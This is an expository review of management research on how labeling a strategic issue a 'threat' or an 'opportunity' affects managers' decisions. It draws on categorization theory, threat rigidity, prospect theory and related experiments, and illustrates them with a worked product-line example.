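# Threat and Opportunity Labels on Strategic Issues: What They Do to Managers' Decisions

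## Strategic issues and the labels put on them

In management research, a strategic issue is a development or trend, inside or outside an organization, that its decision makers think could affect its performance or survival. A new production technology, a pending change in the law and a wave of retirements among skilled staff can all qualify. Senior managers often learn of such an issue from a memo or briefing prepared by someone else, and by then it has usually been labeled a threat or an opportunity. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied how managers come to use these labels and whether the choice between them changes what a firm does next.

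Igor Ansoff, a scholar of corporate planning, introduced the idea of a strategic issue in the 1970s because traditional planning coped badly with surprises. In 1980 he defined one as a forthcoming development likely to have an important impact on the enterprise's ability to meet its objectives. Under this definition, an issue could exist without anyone having noticed it. Later writers defined issues by what managers perceive. *Strategic Issues*, a systematic review of 77 papers by Teixeira, Serra and Miller (2023), lists about twenty definitions, and most of those from 1983 onwards include a word such as "perceived" or "viewed". Jane Dutton, the most influential author in this literature, went furthest with Susan Ashford in 1993, writing that "No issue is inherently strategic." In their view, an issue becomes strategic when top management believes that it matters for performance.

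Teixeira and colleagues object to the perceptual definition because firms can miss issues. At Novo Nordisk, the Danish insulin maker, managers overlooked the weak early signs of a problem, and an unexpected crisis followed. On a strict reading of the definition, the company had no strategic issue until somebody noticed one, which seems wrong. The definition still works well enough for a study of labels, since managers can't label an issue they haven't noticed. But the objection is useful here, because a researcher who wants to find out what a label does needs facts that stay the same while the description of them changes.

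### Why one issue can bear either label

Ansoff pointed out in 1980 that, at an early stage, it can be hard to tell a welcome issue from an unwelcome one. For example, a firm with a product line that earns 100 million a year may see a new technology arriving in its market. The technology may draw away the line's customers, but it may also let the firm reach customers it could never serve before or close an expensive factory. When the memo goes to the executive committee, the known facts are consistent with both possibilities.

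Waiting for more information does not always settle the matter. Strategic issues are usually new to the firm and entangled with other problems, so the question about the technology is also a question about the factory, the sales force and next year's borrowing. Teixeira and colleagues add that managers rarely have enough data for a formal calculation. In *Consequences of Group Composition for the Interpersonal Dynamics of Strategic Issue Processing* (1992), Susan Jackson, who worked with Dutton on threats and opportunities, separated tasks with a verifiable answer from tasks with no "correct" one. She placed many strategic issues in the second group because several solutions may work equally well. If a decision has no correct answer, the issue probably has no correct label either.

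Some issues do not easily fit both labels. A fire in a company's only factory is a threat on almost any reading. The interesting issues are the many that a competent writer could accurately call either a threat or an opportunity.

### Strategic issue diagnosis

Someone still has to turn the scattered signals into an issue and decide what it means. In *Toward understanding strategic issue diagnosis*, Dutton, Fahey and Narayanan (1983) named this activity strategic issue diagnosis and said that researchers on strategic decisions had neglected it. Earlier work had prescribed systems for managing issues from start to finish, while the 1983 paper dealt more narrowly with how people notice an issue, interpret it and give it a meaning they can act on. Their framework has inputs, a process and outputs, and Potter, Minutolo and Lipinski (2010) describe each part in *Key Factors for Shortening Response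 Time in the Strategic Issues Diagnosis Process*.

The inputs are people's existing beliefs (their "cognitive maps"), their political interests, and the characteristics of the issue. In the example, an engineer who watched an earlier technology fail and a sales director whose bonus depends on the old product bring different beliefs and interests to the issue before reading anything about it.

Strategic issue diagnosis has three features. Recursiveness means that people redefine the same issue several times as participants come and go and new data arrive. Retroductivity means that they reason both from general beliefs to the case and from the details of the case to a general view, and fill the gaps with judgment. Heterarchy means that people from different parts of the organization share in the diagnosis, and each may try to push it towards the outcome they prefer.

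In the 1983 model, diagnosis produces assumptions, an understanding of causes and effects, predictions, and finally language and labels such as "threat." The executive who opens the memo starts with that label, and most of the research on labels concerns what happens from then on.

Dutton and Jackson (1987) proposed that people give issues meaning by sorting them into categories, that words call up those categories, and that the meaning then shapes the organization's response. In *Interpretations on Automatic*, Dutton (1993) argued that conditions in organizations often put decision makers "on automatic", so that they diagnose an issue without much conscious effort, using a category they already have. A label in the first line of a memo would be an obvious trigger, though her argument was theoretical and she did not test it in that paper.

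Dutton and Duncan (1987), in *The creation of momentum for change*, offer a rival account in which managers deliberate more. Once something activates diagnosis, decision makers assess how urgent the issue is and how feasible it would be to deal with it, and these assessments determine whether momentum for change builds. Julian and Ofori‐Dankwa (2008), in *Toward an integrative cartography of two strategic issue diagnosis frameworks*, describe the threat–opportunity approach as mainly about automatic and emotional diagnosis and the feasibility–urgency approach as mainly about active deliberation. If they are right, a label should matter most to executives who skim a memo and least to those who work through the urgency and feasibility of each option.

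In a study of 162 members of top management teams, Kuvaas found that managers' cognitive style, the way their team processed information and their organization's scanning of its environment were each related to how they made sense of events. These are correlations, but they fit the 1983 account, in which a diagnosis depends on the manager making it as well as on the facts.

Handing the early work to specialists seems to save time. In a questionnaire study around Pittsburgh, Potter and colleagues found quicker diagnosis where the staff who gather competitive intelligence had formal roles, and quicker responses where that group had an executive sponsor. They reasoned that such staff spare decision makers from repeatedly reassessing an issue. A drawback the study did not measure is that executives who do not reopen the diagnosis also adopt the staff's label.

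### What separates a threat from an opportunity

Dutton and Jackson described a threat as negative, likely to bring loss, and largely outside the decision maker's control, and an opportunity as positive, likely to bring gain, and largely within the decision maker's control. They then tested these three dimensions with managers in a study published in 1988.

Gain often comes with control and loss with a lack of it, but not always. A firm whose main patent expires in five years faces a likely loss that it may be fully able to prevent. If the price of its raw material suddenly falls, it gains from something it did not control. Neither case completely fits the definition of a threat or an opportunity, so a manager who has to choose one label must give one dimension more weight than another.

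Different theories also emphasize different dimensions. Control matters most to threat rigidity, the claim that people and organizations under threat narrow the information they consider and fall back on familiar responses. Loss and gain matter most to prospect theory, a psychological account in which people take more risk to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber (2001), in *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, therefore separated control from loss and gain. A study that combines the dimensions into a single score from "threat" to "opportunity" cannot show which one produced an effect.

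Managers may think in terms of threats and opportunities less than researchers do. Of the 66 post-1987 papers in the review by Teixeira and colleagues, 38 used the threat–opportunity scheme, far more than used any other. In *Important Dimensions of Strategic Issues*, Dutton, Walton and Abrahamson (1989) studied how decision makers at the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey sorted their issues, and found striking differences from what the literature assumed. In the 1,376 definitions that Gerald Smith (1995) collected of problems managers described in accounts of organizational situations, "opportunity" appeared seven times and "threat" did not appear.

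Smith had asked about problems, so opportunities were unlikely to come up and the seven is weak evidence. The zero is harder to dismiss. Teixeira and colleagues suspect that the method produces the categories, because researchers give managers a "pre-packaged" issue, ask whether it is a threat or an opportunity, and get an answer in those words. This is a serious criticism of research on how managers think, but less so of research on how they respond, because organizations also give managers pre-packaged issues. The SWOT grid, a standard planning template, has boxes headed "opportunities" and "threats" for people to fill in.

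### Facts, label, wording and perception

Studies of "threat framing" often run together four things that a drafter or researcher could vary, or measure, separately.

The facts are what is true of the issue however it is described, including what the product line earns, who owns the technology, and the size and likelihood of each option's payoff. The label is the word "threat" or "opportunity" in the document. The gain or loss frame is the wording of the outcomes, which a drafter can present as gains from a low reference point or losses from a high one. Perception is how the manager privately interprets all of this. An executive can read "opportunity" in the first line and reasonably think that the department is about to lose its budget.

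The example of the product line makes the differences concrete. The firm has two options. Under option A the line ends up earning 50 million a year for certain. Under option B it has an even chance of earning 100 million or nothing. On average B also yields 50 million (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0), so arithmetic alone does not favour either. Here is an opening in which the drafter's only choice is the label:

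> The committee should treat the following as a strategic threat. A new technology is entering the market for a product line that earns us 100 million a year. Under option A, the line will certainly earn 50 million a year. Under option B, it has an even chance of earning 100 million a year or nothing.

A second memo is identical to this one except that it says "opportunity" instead of "threat." If two similar groups of managers each read a different version and choose differently, the word caused the difference. Responding to the label can be reasonable, because the drafter may know more than the memo contains and have chosen the word accordingly. But if the drafter knows nothing more, or picked the word for effect, relying on the label will mislead managers.

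Next, the drafter drops the label and rewords the outcomes. In the gain version they count up from zero:

> A new technology is entering the market for a product line that earns us 100 million a year. Option A secures 50 million a year for certain. Option B has an even chance of securing 100 million a year or nothing.

In the loss version they count down from today's earnings:

> A new technology is entering the market for a product line that earns us 100 million a year. Option A loses us 50 million a year for certain. Option B has an even chance of losing us nothing or 100 million a year.

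The two versions describe the same outcome, since securing 50 out of 100 means losing the other 50. Neither contains the word "threat" or "opportunity", so evidence about gain and loss wording is not automatically evidence about labels, even though the loss version sounds more threatening.

Finally, the drafter has different facts to report:

> A new technology is entering the market for a product line that earns us 100 million a year. Under option A, the line will earn 150 million a year for certain. Under option B, it has equal chances of earning 200 million or 100 million a year.

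As in the original case, the sure option equals the average of the gamble, and the gamble's two outcomes are 100 million apart. But today's earnings are now the worst outcome instead of the best. Most people would call this an opportunity without being prompted. A manager who accepts the gamble here and refuses it in the original case makes no mistake, because an unlucky draw there wipes out the product line, while here it leaves earnings where they are today. The facts could also change while the payoffs stay the same. For example, a memo might report that the firm holds the key patents, or that a rival does, which would change how much control the firm has.

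Many studies change at least two of three things at once: the label, the wording of the outcomes and the facts. Participants in the "threat" condition may read the word, a description in terms of losses and a story about a hostile competitor. If they then choose differently from the "opportunity" group, nobody can tell which of these was responsible. The later sections therefore classify studies by which of the three the researchers changed. Researchers cannot set managers' perceptions directly, so they have to ask about them, usually through a questionnaire. A manager's reported sense of threat may reflect the label, the wording, the facts or the manager's own history with the product.

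## Theories of what a threat label does to decisions

Three theories give different accounts of how the executive committee would respond to the first version of the memo, which calls the new technology "a strategic threat" and lists the two options. Categorization theory, which Dutton and Jackson applied to strategic issues in 1987, concerns what the word "threat" brings to mind. Threat rigidity concerns how a sense of threat affects the flow of information and the distribution of authority. Prospect theory concerns how people value gains and losses. Only categorization theory is about labels. Threat rigidity applies to a label only if the word "threat" makes readers feel threatened, and prospect theory only if it makes them see the outcomes as losses, and the word may do neither.

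### The word calls up a category

Dutton and Jackson's idea that a word calls up a category came from psychology. Gooding's (1989) dissertation on how managers frame decisions, *Structuring Strategic Problems*, explained the mechanism in more detail using research on schemas, the organized bundles of knowledge that people build from experience. A schema has slots, and each slot has a usual value and a range of acceptable values. Someone who sees a swan on a lake can observe its long neck and white feathers but not the size of its wings. The observer fills that empty slot with "large" from the swan schema, without noticing that this part came from memory.

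The category "threat" has slots too. The memo about the new technology leaves out whether the firm could license it. A reader who sees the issue as a threat will tend to assume that it couldn't, because one has little control over threats, while a reader of the "opportunity" memo will tend to assume that it could. If this is how labels work, they should have the most effect in short memos, which leave the most slots empty.

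Dutton and Jackson argued that once decision makers have categorized an issue, they notice and remember information that fits the category and interpret ambiguous information to match it. If a customer starts testing the new technology, the committee that sees a threat concludes that the customer is leaving, while the committee that sees an opportunity concludes that demand is growing. Gooding gives the example of a competitor that launches a promotional campaign. Managers who assume that the competitor will take sales from them may cut prices and give up margin, while managers who expect the whole market to grow may propose a joint campaign.

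Information that contradicts a category strongly enough can lead people to drop it, because a fact outside a schema's acceptable range may call up a different schema. Gooding tested a similar idea with 180 managers from 98 auto-supplier firms. When he gave them information that contradicted their first reading of a case, they were more likely to reinterpret the earlier data if those data had been equivocal. This is mildly reassuring, because a label can influence decisions most when the issue is equivocal. But his managers had formed their first reading from data about the case, and people may be slower to abandon a label that came from a trusted colleague.

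Dutton and Jackson used this psychology to predict what organizations do. They expected more people to take part in resolving an issue when decision makers call it an opportunity than when they call it a threat. They expected managers to meet a threat with changes inside the organization and an opportunity with actions aimed at the outside world, and to take larger actions in response to threats. The prediction about direction follows from managers' sense of control. Those who think they can't influence a market can still close a factory or cut a budget. The prediction about size makes sense if people work harder to avert a loss than to secure an equal gain. In the running example, the "threat" memo should lead to something like closing the old factory, and the "opportunity" memo to a pilot sale to new customers. These predictions concern the size and direction of an action, not its risk.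 Closing a factory, for example, is drastic, but its results may be easy to foresee.

In *Linking Issue Labels And Managerial Actions*, Ashmos, Duchon and Bodensteiner tested the hypothesis about participation, which they said had no empirical support at the time. Using data from high-ranking executives in 21 defense contractors, they found that top executives took part significantly less in resolving issues labeled as crises than issues labeled as opportunities. The size of the gap depended on how much a firm's climate favored participation and information processing. This supports Dutton and Jackson, but "crisis" is a stronger word than "threat", and a crisis leaves little time for meetings regardless of its label.

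Alan Meyer's 1982 study of hospitals during a physicians' strike, which Gooding describes, is harder to reconcile with the 1987 hypotheses. One administrator saw the strike as a crisis, did little beyond trying to "weather the storm", and suffered substantial losses. Another called it a "good experiment", quickly adapted the hospital's internal operations, and made a profit. Both the size and the direction of these responses run against the hypotheses, though two hospitals can't settle much. Meyer himself thought the difference lay in each hospital's ideology, meaning the beliefs its members shared, which could have produced both the interpretation and the response.

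### Threat narrows information and control

The administrator who sat out the strike behaved more as Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton would have expected. In 1981 they proposed that threat affects individuals, groups and organizations in similar ways. Amabile and Conti (1999) summarize their definition of threat as an external event or circumstance in which people perceive impending harm to their vital interests. They argued that people under threat restrict information, attending to fewer things, using fewer channels and relying more on what they already believe. Threat also constricts control, so that fewer people have influence and it moves up the hierarchy. Both changes push people towards their dominant response, the one they have learned best. The argument was based on a review of existing research, not new data.

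The evidence for individuals came mostly from experiments on stress in the 1940s and 1950s. A person under stress concentrates on the most prominent cues, misses the peripheral ones and falls back on habit. In the running example, a worried sales director might reread the product line's sales figures several times and never open the appendix on licensing. Her range of behavior shrinks even if no one takes any authority away from her.

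The theory makes two opposite predictions for groups, and people who cite it often leave one out. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the 1981 paper, the familiar prediction applies when members attribute the threat to an outside source and believe they can prevail. The group then becomes more cohesive, rallies to its leader, ignores unusual solutions and plays down dissent. When members blame failings inside the organization, or don't expect to win, cohesion falls, the leader's position weakens, dissenters speak up and control loosens.

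This reversal matters to anyone who writes the memo, because the same threat could accurately be described as "A rival has developed a new technology" or as "We put off investing for ten years and a rival has overtaken us". The theory predicts that the first description will narrow the committee's discussion and the second will start an argument.

Staw and his co-authors also used their account of groups to question groupthink, Irving Janis's theory that cohesive groups suppress doubts and so make bad decisions. Every case on which Janis built the theory involved an external threat, so the threat may have triggered the process. They cited an experiment in which greater cohesiveness did not worsen decisions, contrary to Janis's prediction.

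For organizations, they relied on studies of crisis and retrenchment, where decisions move upwards and leaders depend on fewer sources. Dutton (1986), in *The Processing of Crisis and Non-Crisis Strategic Issues*, traced several issues through one organization and found preliminary support for the claim that decision makers centralize authority during a crisis. Her data also lent support to the idea that they devote more resources to crisis issues and produce more causal explanations. These increases don't look much like a general shutdown, but they are compatible with threat rigidity if the resources go to familiar activities and the explanations all resemble one another. The number of explanations alone can't show whether they do. Later case research dealt with part of this difficulty by separating resource rigidity, a failure to change where money goes, from routine rigidity, a failure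 to change how people use it.

The 1981 paper treats rigidity as useful in some situations and harmful in others. When change is incremental, a response that worked before may work again, and a tight chain of command can carry it out quickly. When change is radical, past learning no longer applies and rigidity makes the threat worse. For example, a firm's long experience of cutting costs will help if a new technology is only a cheaper way of making the same product, but cutting costs will waste time if the technology makes the product unnecessary. The committee may have to act before it knows which kind of change it faces.

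People now use the term with much less of this balance. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) complain that "threat rigidity" has become pejorative, which the 1981 authors did not intend. Plotnick, Turoff and Van Den Eede (2009), in *Reexamining threat rigidity*, keep the condition, writing that rigidity can be maladaptive in a new or very large crisis. They add that organizations can reduce it, for instance with crew resource management principles, which airlines use to train crews to share information and speak up.

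### Losses make gambles attractive

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979. In their account, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, often the status quo, and each further unit of gain or loss matters a little less than the one before. Losses also weigh more than gains of the same size. A value function expresses all of this, where x is the change from the reference point:

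- for gains, v(x) = x^0.88
- for losses, v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88

The exponent of 0.88 produces the diminishing sensitivity, and the factor of 2.25 produces the loss aversion. Both are median estimates that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, from 25 graduate students who chose between gambles for money. They illustrate how the theory works, but they shouldn't be expected to describe a particular executive committee.

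Take the gain and loss versions of the memo. In millions a year, the two options have these values:

| Wording | Option A (certain) | Option B (even chance) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 50^0.88 = 31.3 | 0.5 × 100^0.88 = 28.8 | A |
| Losses | −2.25 × 50^0.88 = −70.4 | 0.5 × (−2.25 × 100^0.88) = −64.7 | B |

The choice reverses even though the outcomes are the same. The first 50 million of gain is worth more than the second, so risking it for the second seems foolish. The first 50 million of loss also hurts more than the second, so a manager who already faces that loss will risk losing another 50 million for a chance of losing nothing.

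The flip comes entirely from the exponent. People often attribute it to loss aversion, but the loss-aversion factor of 2.25 multiplies both options in the lower row and cancels out. Loss aversion matters when one option mixes gains with losses. For example, an even chance of gaining or losing 50 million has a value of −19.5, so the manager turns it down even though its average is zero.

According to the function, a manager who reads about gains will accept option A if it secures more than about 45.5 million a year, while a manager who reads about losses will accept it only if it leaves the line earning more than about 54.5 million. The wording therefore changes the decision only when option A secures an amount between those two figures.

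The calculation leaves out the second part of the theory, in which people also distort probabilities. Including it, with the 1992 estimates, makes both preferences stronger. Gooding describes work by Levin and colleagues (1986), who traced the framing effect to the weight people give to the chance of a gain or loss, not to the value they place on the outcome. If that is right, the value function predicts the choices here correctly, but partly for the wrong reason.

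This arithmetic applies to a label only if the label sets the reference point. That is plausible, because "threat" suggests that the firm has something to lose, which encourages the reader to measure losses from today's 100 million, while "opportunity" encourages the reader to measure gains from something lower. But a chief financial officer who measures everything against the budget will probably keep doing so under either label.

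The theory also makes an odd prediction about the version of the case with better facts. In that version, the line will earn 150 million for certain or has equal chances of earning 200 million or 100 million. Measured from today's earnings, the choice is between a certain gain of 50 million and an even chance of gaining 100 million or nothing, so the values are again 31.3 for the certain option and 28.8 for the gamble. The theory therefore predicts that managers will refuse this gamble, even though its worst outcome is the status quo, but will accept the gamble in the version with worse facts, where the worst outcome destroys the product line.

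In explaining how managers commit resources, prospect theory has mainly been applied to failing projects. According to Gooding, Glen Whyte argued in 1986 that bad news about a project can lead managers to see the next funding decision as a choice among losses. Stopping means accepting a certain loss, while paying for another year leaves a chance of avoiding it, so they put in more money than they should.

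### Opposite predictions from the same memo

Threat rigidity and prospect theory can predict opposite choices. Suppose a firm has two options. Under option A, it keeps its existing product and cuts prices to hold on to some of its customers, which will certainly leave earnings of 50 million. Under option B, it rebuilds the line around the new technology, with an even chance of earning 100 million or nothing. Threat rigidity predicts that a committee will consult fewer people, leave the decision to the chief executive and pick A, which is what the firm knows how to do. Prospect theory predicts that the committee will see A as a sure loss of 50 million and pick B.

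The theories also differ on attention. Staw and his co-authors expected a narrower search, whereas Kahneman suggested in 1973 that the prospect of loss speeds up the processing of information and the search for solutions, which makes unfamiliar solutions more likely to come up. George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues drew on both lines of work in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change* (2006). They point out that the 1981 paper does not explicitly discuss opportunities, but infer from its arguments that an opportunity gives managers a sense of mastery and so lets them leave their routines. An "opportunity" memo should then push a committee towards B under threat rigidity and towards A under prospect theory. Because the two theories predict opposite effects, a study that averaged over both kinds of reader might find none.

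But whether the theories disagree depends on how I filled in the options. Suppose instead that option A is to hand the product line over to a rival for a fee of 50 million a year, something the firm has never done, and option B is to carry on as usual and hope that customers stay. Now B is both the familiar course and the gamble, so both theories predict that managers will choose it.

 

Continuing to fund a failing project is also both habitual and risky. George and colleagues concede in a footnote that taking no action could count as risk-seeking under threat, but they set the complication aside. It deserves more attention, because a finding that threatened managers stuck with the existing business favors threat rigidity over prospect theory only if the existing business was also the safer choice.

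### Separating lost resources from lost control

George and colleagues try to reconcile the two theories by applying each to a different kind of threat. Later surveys of managers had found only two of Dutton and Jackson's three dimensions, the loss or gain of resources and of control. George and colleagues argue that prospect theory is about resources, since its original problems concerned money and lives, and that threat rigidity is about control, since the studies behind it described surroundings too chaotic for anyone to manage. They therefore predict that people about to lose resources will take risks, that people about to lose control will fall back on convention, and that the reverse will hold for gains.

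Their own subject is legitimacy, the acceptance that an organization needs from regulators, funders and its peers. In that setting the cautious response is to copy what respected organizations do, and the risky one is to depart from it. They illustrate the four combinations with published cases:

| What is at stake | Prospect of loss | Prospect of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Departure: as state funding shrank, the University of Wisconsin System turned to "qualitative narratives" in its budgeting | Conformity: cities copied the civil service practices of more established cities |
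| Control | Conformity: activist groups adopted the structures that their various constituents expected | Departure: new professional associations in finance claimed the right to govern their field |

The split depends on managers being able to tell the two dimensions apart, and the evidence suggests that they partly can. In the studies George and colleagues cite, ratings of the two correlate at between 0.50 and 0.56, so each explains only a quarter to a third of the variation in the other. Interviews that James March and Zur Shapira published in 1987 also support the distinction. The managers agreed with prospect theory that risks are easier to justify when a firm is missing its targets. But they also thought risks more warranted when ample assets assured them that they would keep control of the firm's future, and less warranted when a lack of control made the decision feel like gambling.

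George and colleagues collected no data to test the proposal, and they sorted the published cases after the outcomes were known. They classified the Wisconsin case as a loss of resources. They classified another case, in which employers adopted formal procedures in response to equal employment rules, as a loss of control. Someone could easily argue the reverse, because a university that loses its state funding also loses control over its plans, and an employer that breaks the rules may lose money. The definition of threat that Amabile and Conti take from the 1981 theory also doesn't mention control, and the harm to "vital interests" that it does mention surely includes running out of money.

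The other problem is that many issues threaten both resources and control. Dutton and Duncan, whose own approach centers on feasibility and urgency, had linked greater resources to greater control. George and colleagues predict that when managers can't tell which is at stake, the organization will respond to both threats, with real action on whatever the more powerful outside party threatens and symbolic action on the rest. This prediction is testable if the researcher determines which party is more powerful before looking at what the firm did. Otherwise, almost any mixture of bold and conventional behavior would fit the model.

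*Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, a survey that treated the two dimensions separately, partly supports the idea. Threats had the effects the literature predicted, but opportunities did not.

William Ocasio had suggested a related distinction in 1995, that prospect theory deals with options whose odds people know and threat rigidity with options whose odds nobody knows. By this distinction, the running example belongs to prospect theory because the memo states an even chance. Real memos about new technologies can seldom state the odds. Writing "50 per cent" when the odds are unknown may therefore affect the decision more than choosing between "threat" and "opportunity", though nobody in this debate seems to have tested that comparison.

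### Targets and survival

March and Shapira proposed in a 1992 paper on risk and the focus of attention that decision makers attend to one of two reference points, either a target, such as last year's profit, or the point at which the firm runs out of resources and fails. Managers who focus on the target take more risk the further they fall below it, much as prospect theory predicts. Managers who focus on survival take less risk as failure comes closer. This resembles threat rigidity, but the explanation does not require stress or narrowed information.

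Suppose the product line is the firm's only income and the firm owes its bank 40 million a year. Option A leaves 50 million and covers the debt, while option B carries an even chance of default. A chief executive focused on the target of 100 million will be drawn to B, and one focused on the bank will choose A. But a focus on survival does not always lead to caution. If the debt is 60 million, option A guarantees default and only option B can save the firm.

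This account and the one by George and colleagues make different predictions about a firm that is close to ruin but in control of its situation, for example because it owns the patents and can choose when to launch. George and colleagues would expect the firm to take risks, because it stands to lose resources but not control. March and Shapira would expect caution if its managers are thinking about survival. The gap narrows under extreme uncertainty and loss, where George and colleagues note that the predictions of prospect theory come to resemble those of threat rigidity.

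The label "threat" is ambiguous because it fits either focus. "This technology threatens our profit target" and "this technology threatens the company" use the same word but could lead to opposite choices. If an experimenter compares "threat" with "opportunity" without saying what is threatened, each participant has to decide that for themselves.

### How researchers have used threat rigidity

After more than forty years of research on threat rigidity, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the work in *Old Habits Die Hard*, published in the *Journal of Management*. They concluded that, although the theory is popular in many fields, studies have not been faithful to its assumptions and core arguments, and its development has been limited. This is a serious problem because a loose version of the theory is very easy to confirm. A firm that changes little after a bad year may be rigid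 because of threat, but it may also be short of cash, or its managers may have good reasons to stay on course. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to measure whether managers considered less information and whether authority moved upwards. Testing the group-level predictions would also require knowing whom the managers blamed and whether they expected to win.

DeBode and colleagues ask researchers to clarify which threats produce rigid responses, explore the conditions under which the theory holds, and use methods that can follow the effects across levels and over time. Asija and Ringov, in *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism*, partly meet the last request. They combined data on firms over time with a quasi-natural experiment, in which circumstances outside the researchers' control assign firms to conditions. They found that the threat of losing knowledge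 can make firms less dynamic in their research and development, and they identified when firms stay adaptive. Because the threat was a fact about the firms' situation, the study can't show what would have happened if someone had described the same situation as an opportunity.

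## How managers sort issues into threats and opportunities

The label a drafter gives an issue can only matter when the facts leave some doubt about whether it is a threat or an opportunity. A fire in a company's only factory leaves almost none. It therefore helps to know how managers label issues on their own. Researchers who study this treat the label as a result rather than a cause. They give managers facts about an issue, or follow them as they deal with one, and ask to what extent they see it as a threat or an opportunity.

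### The characteristics behind each label

*Discerning Threats and Opportunities* (1988), by Susan Jackson and Jane Dutton, reports two studies. In the first, they asked general managers and strategic planners which characteristics they associated with "threat" and which with "opportunity." According to Gooding's 1989 review, the characteristics that best separated the two were the three dimensions Dutton and Jackson had proposed in 1987.

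Among the other characteristics, "major issue" fitted both threats and opportunities, while some, such as "a crisis", fitted only one of the two. Jackson and Dutton concluded that threat and opportunity are not necessarily opposite ends of one scale. An issue can become more threatening without becoming less of an opportunity. In the running example, this would happen if the new technology turned out to be taking customers faster and to have a larger market than expected.

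Because "major issue" fits both "threat" and "opportunity", the committee will probably think the issue is major if it reads either word. A drafter who wanted the committee to pass over the technology would avoid both words and write something like "a development in production methods".

In their second study, Jackson and Dutton ran an experiment in which MBA alumni read scenarios about eight issues. For each issue, some readers learned of characteristics distinctive of a threat or an opportunity, and others got ambiguous information. In the running example, one reader might learn that the firm holds the key patents and expects to gain customers, and another that a rival holds them and customers are leaving. The alumni labeled the issues largely as predicted, reporting a threat when the information was typical of one. The characteristics that managers link to a label therefore also lead them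 to apply it, which limits what a drafter can do with the word alone.

Jackson and Dutton used eight issues because they expected the effect to hold across very different subjects, but its size varied from one scenario to another. This could mean that readers tend to give some issues the same label whatever the memo says about them. However, each issue always appeared at the same point in the sequence, so the order may have caused the variation. By the eighth scenario, readers may have been tired or may have guessed what the researchers were testing.

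### The threat bias

The experiment also suggested that managers are more sensitive to the characteristics of threats than to those of opportunities. Jackson and Dutton called this a threat bias.

Suppose a manager gives each sign of a threat a weight of 3 and each sign of an opportunity a weight of 2. A memo with two signs of each scores 6 for threat and 4 for opportunity, so the manager sees the issue as a threat. A third sign of opportunity would make the scores equal.

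An issue can be ambiguous because the evidence is mixed or because there is hardly any. The bias should matter mainly when the evidence is mixed. If a memo reports that a new technology will take some customers and attract others, the manager will lean towards "threat". If it reports only that the technology exists, the manager has no signs of threat or opportunity to weigh, so greater sensitivity to threats makes little difference. The finding therefore does not show that managers assume the worst whenever they are in doubt, though people sometimes describe it that way.

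It is less clear how the bias affects a drafter's ability to sway managers with a label. If 70 of 100 managers would see a mixed issue as a threat without any label, the word "threat" can change the minds of at most the other 30, while "opportunity" could change the minds of up to 70. But managers who are especially alert to signs of threat may respond more strongly to the word "threat", and may stop believing the word "opportunity" when they reach the paragraph about lost customers. Jackson and Dutton's experiment doesn't settle which effect is larger, because it varied the characteristics of the issues and not the label.

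A busy manager has some reason to look harder for threats, because a firm can usually survive missing an opportunity, but missing one serious threat can ruin it. If all of a firm's managers do this, however, the firm will tend to pursue too few of its mixed issues as opportunities.

### What evokes a frame and what changes it

Gooding asked similar questions of managers in the auto-supply industry, but he let them classify issues as strengths or weaknesses inside the firm as well as opportunities or threats outside it. He suspected that Dutton and Jackson's third dimension, control, partly reflected whether an issue came from inside or outside the firm, since managers are more likely to feel in control of their own firm than of its market.

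To build his scenarios, he first needed facts that managers clearly connect with either an internal or an external cause. He asked 52 managers from 16 firms in Michigan to rate how well 40 pieces of bad news fitted their image of a problem. Of these managers, 29 considered a problem caused inside the firm, and the other 23 considered one caused outside it. The closing of export markets fitted an external problem much better, and falling customer satisfaction fitted an internal one much better. He had tried mixing good news with bad in an earlier field test, but those managers responded to whether the news was good or bad and ignored where it came from. This suggests that managers notice gain or loss before anything else.

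One item in the ratings, "Competitors are successfully introducing more efficient production technologies," closely resembles the running example. It fitted the two kinds of problem about equally well. Managers who read this about their own industry could reasonably blame either the market or themselves.

For the main experiment, 180 top and middle managers read a scenario in three parts. The first part contained four facts, either all favorable or all unfavorable. Depending on the version, the facts pointed outside the firm, inside it, or equally to both. Gooding also measured whether each manager habitually looked inside or outside the firm for explanations, and he expected this habit to determine their interpretations when the facts pointed both ways. The habit was unrelated to the managers' interpretations, which varied instead with the presence of distinctive facts and, in particular,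 with how strongly those facts suggested a probable gain or loss.

This fits the 1988 experiment and also suggests that the facts of an issue strongly influence how managers label it. Managers may still have habits of interpretation. Someone who always looks outside the firm may see either threats or opportunities there, and the measure of habit could not distinguish a pessimist from an optimist.

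Contradictory information in the second part of the scenario made managers more likely to reinterpret equivocal facts. In this study, equivocal facts fitted a threat and a weakness equally well, or an opportunity and a strength. None fitted both a threat and an opportunity, so the finding does not show that a clever drafter can turn an equivocal threat into an opportunity.

Suppose a manager reads that the firm's suppliers are becoming less reliable and sees this as a threat, then learns that several rivals are leaving the market, which looks like an opportunity. On Gooding's account, the manager can easily reconcile the two facts by blaming the supply trouble on poor purchasing inside the firm. The threat then becomes a weakness, and the manager can see the market as an opportunity, though the supply trouble remains. A drafter could exploit this by describing a problem as the firm's own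 failing, which makes the outside world look more promising.

### Whether more information settles the label

Executives who are unsure whether an issue is a threat or an opportunity often ask for more research. In *Information Gathering and Changes in Threat and Opportunity Perceptions* (2007), Anderson and Nichols studied how such research affects managers' interpretations. They followed managers over time as the managers gathered information about an ambiguous strategic issue and recorded how they did so.

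Managers who spent more time searching for information came to see the issue as more of a threat, while those who found more diverse information came to see it as less of one. Neither search time nor the diversity of information affected how much they saw the issue as an opportunity.

Time and diversity have opposite effects, so "do more research" is an incomplete instruction. An analyst who spends a month reading reports by the same three consultants will probably come back more pessimistic than one who spends the month talking to customers, engineers and a patent lawyer. The threat bias may explain the effect of time. A longer search turns up more signs of both threat and opportunity, and if managers give more weight to the signs of threat, their worry will grow faster than their hope. But if this were the explanation, perceptions of opportunity should also grow somewhat, and Anderson and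 Nichols found no such growth.

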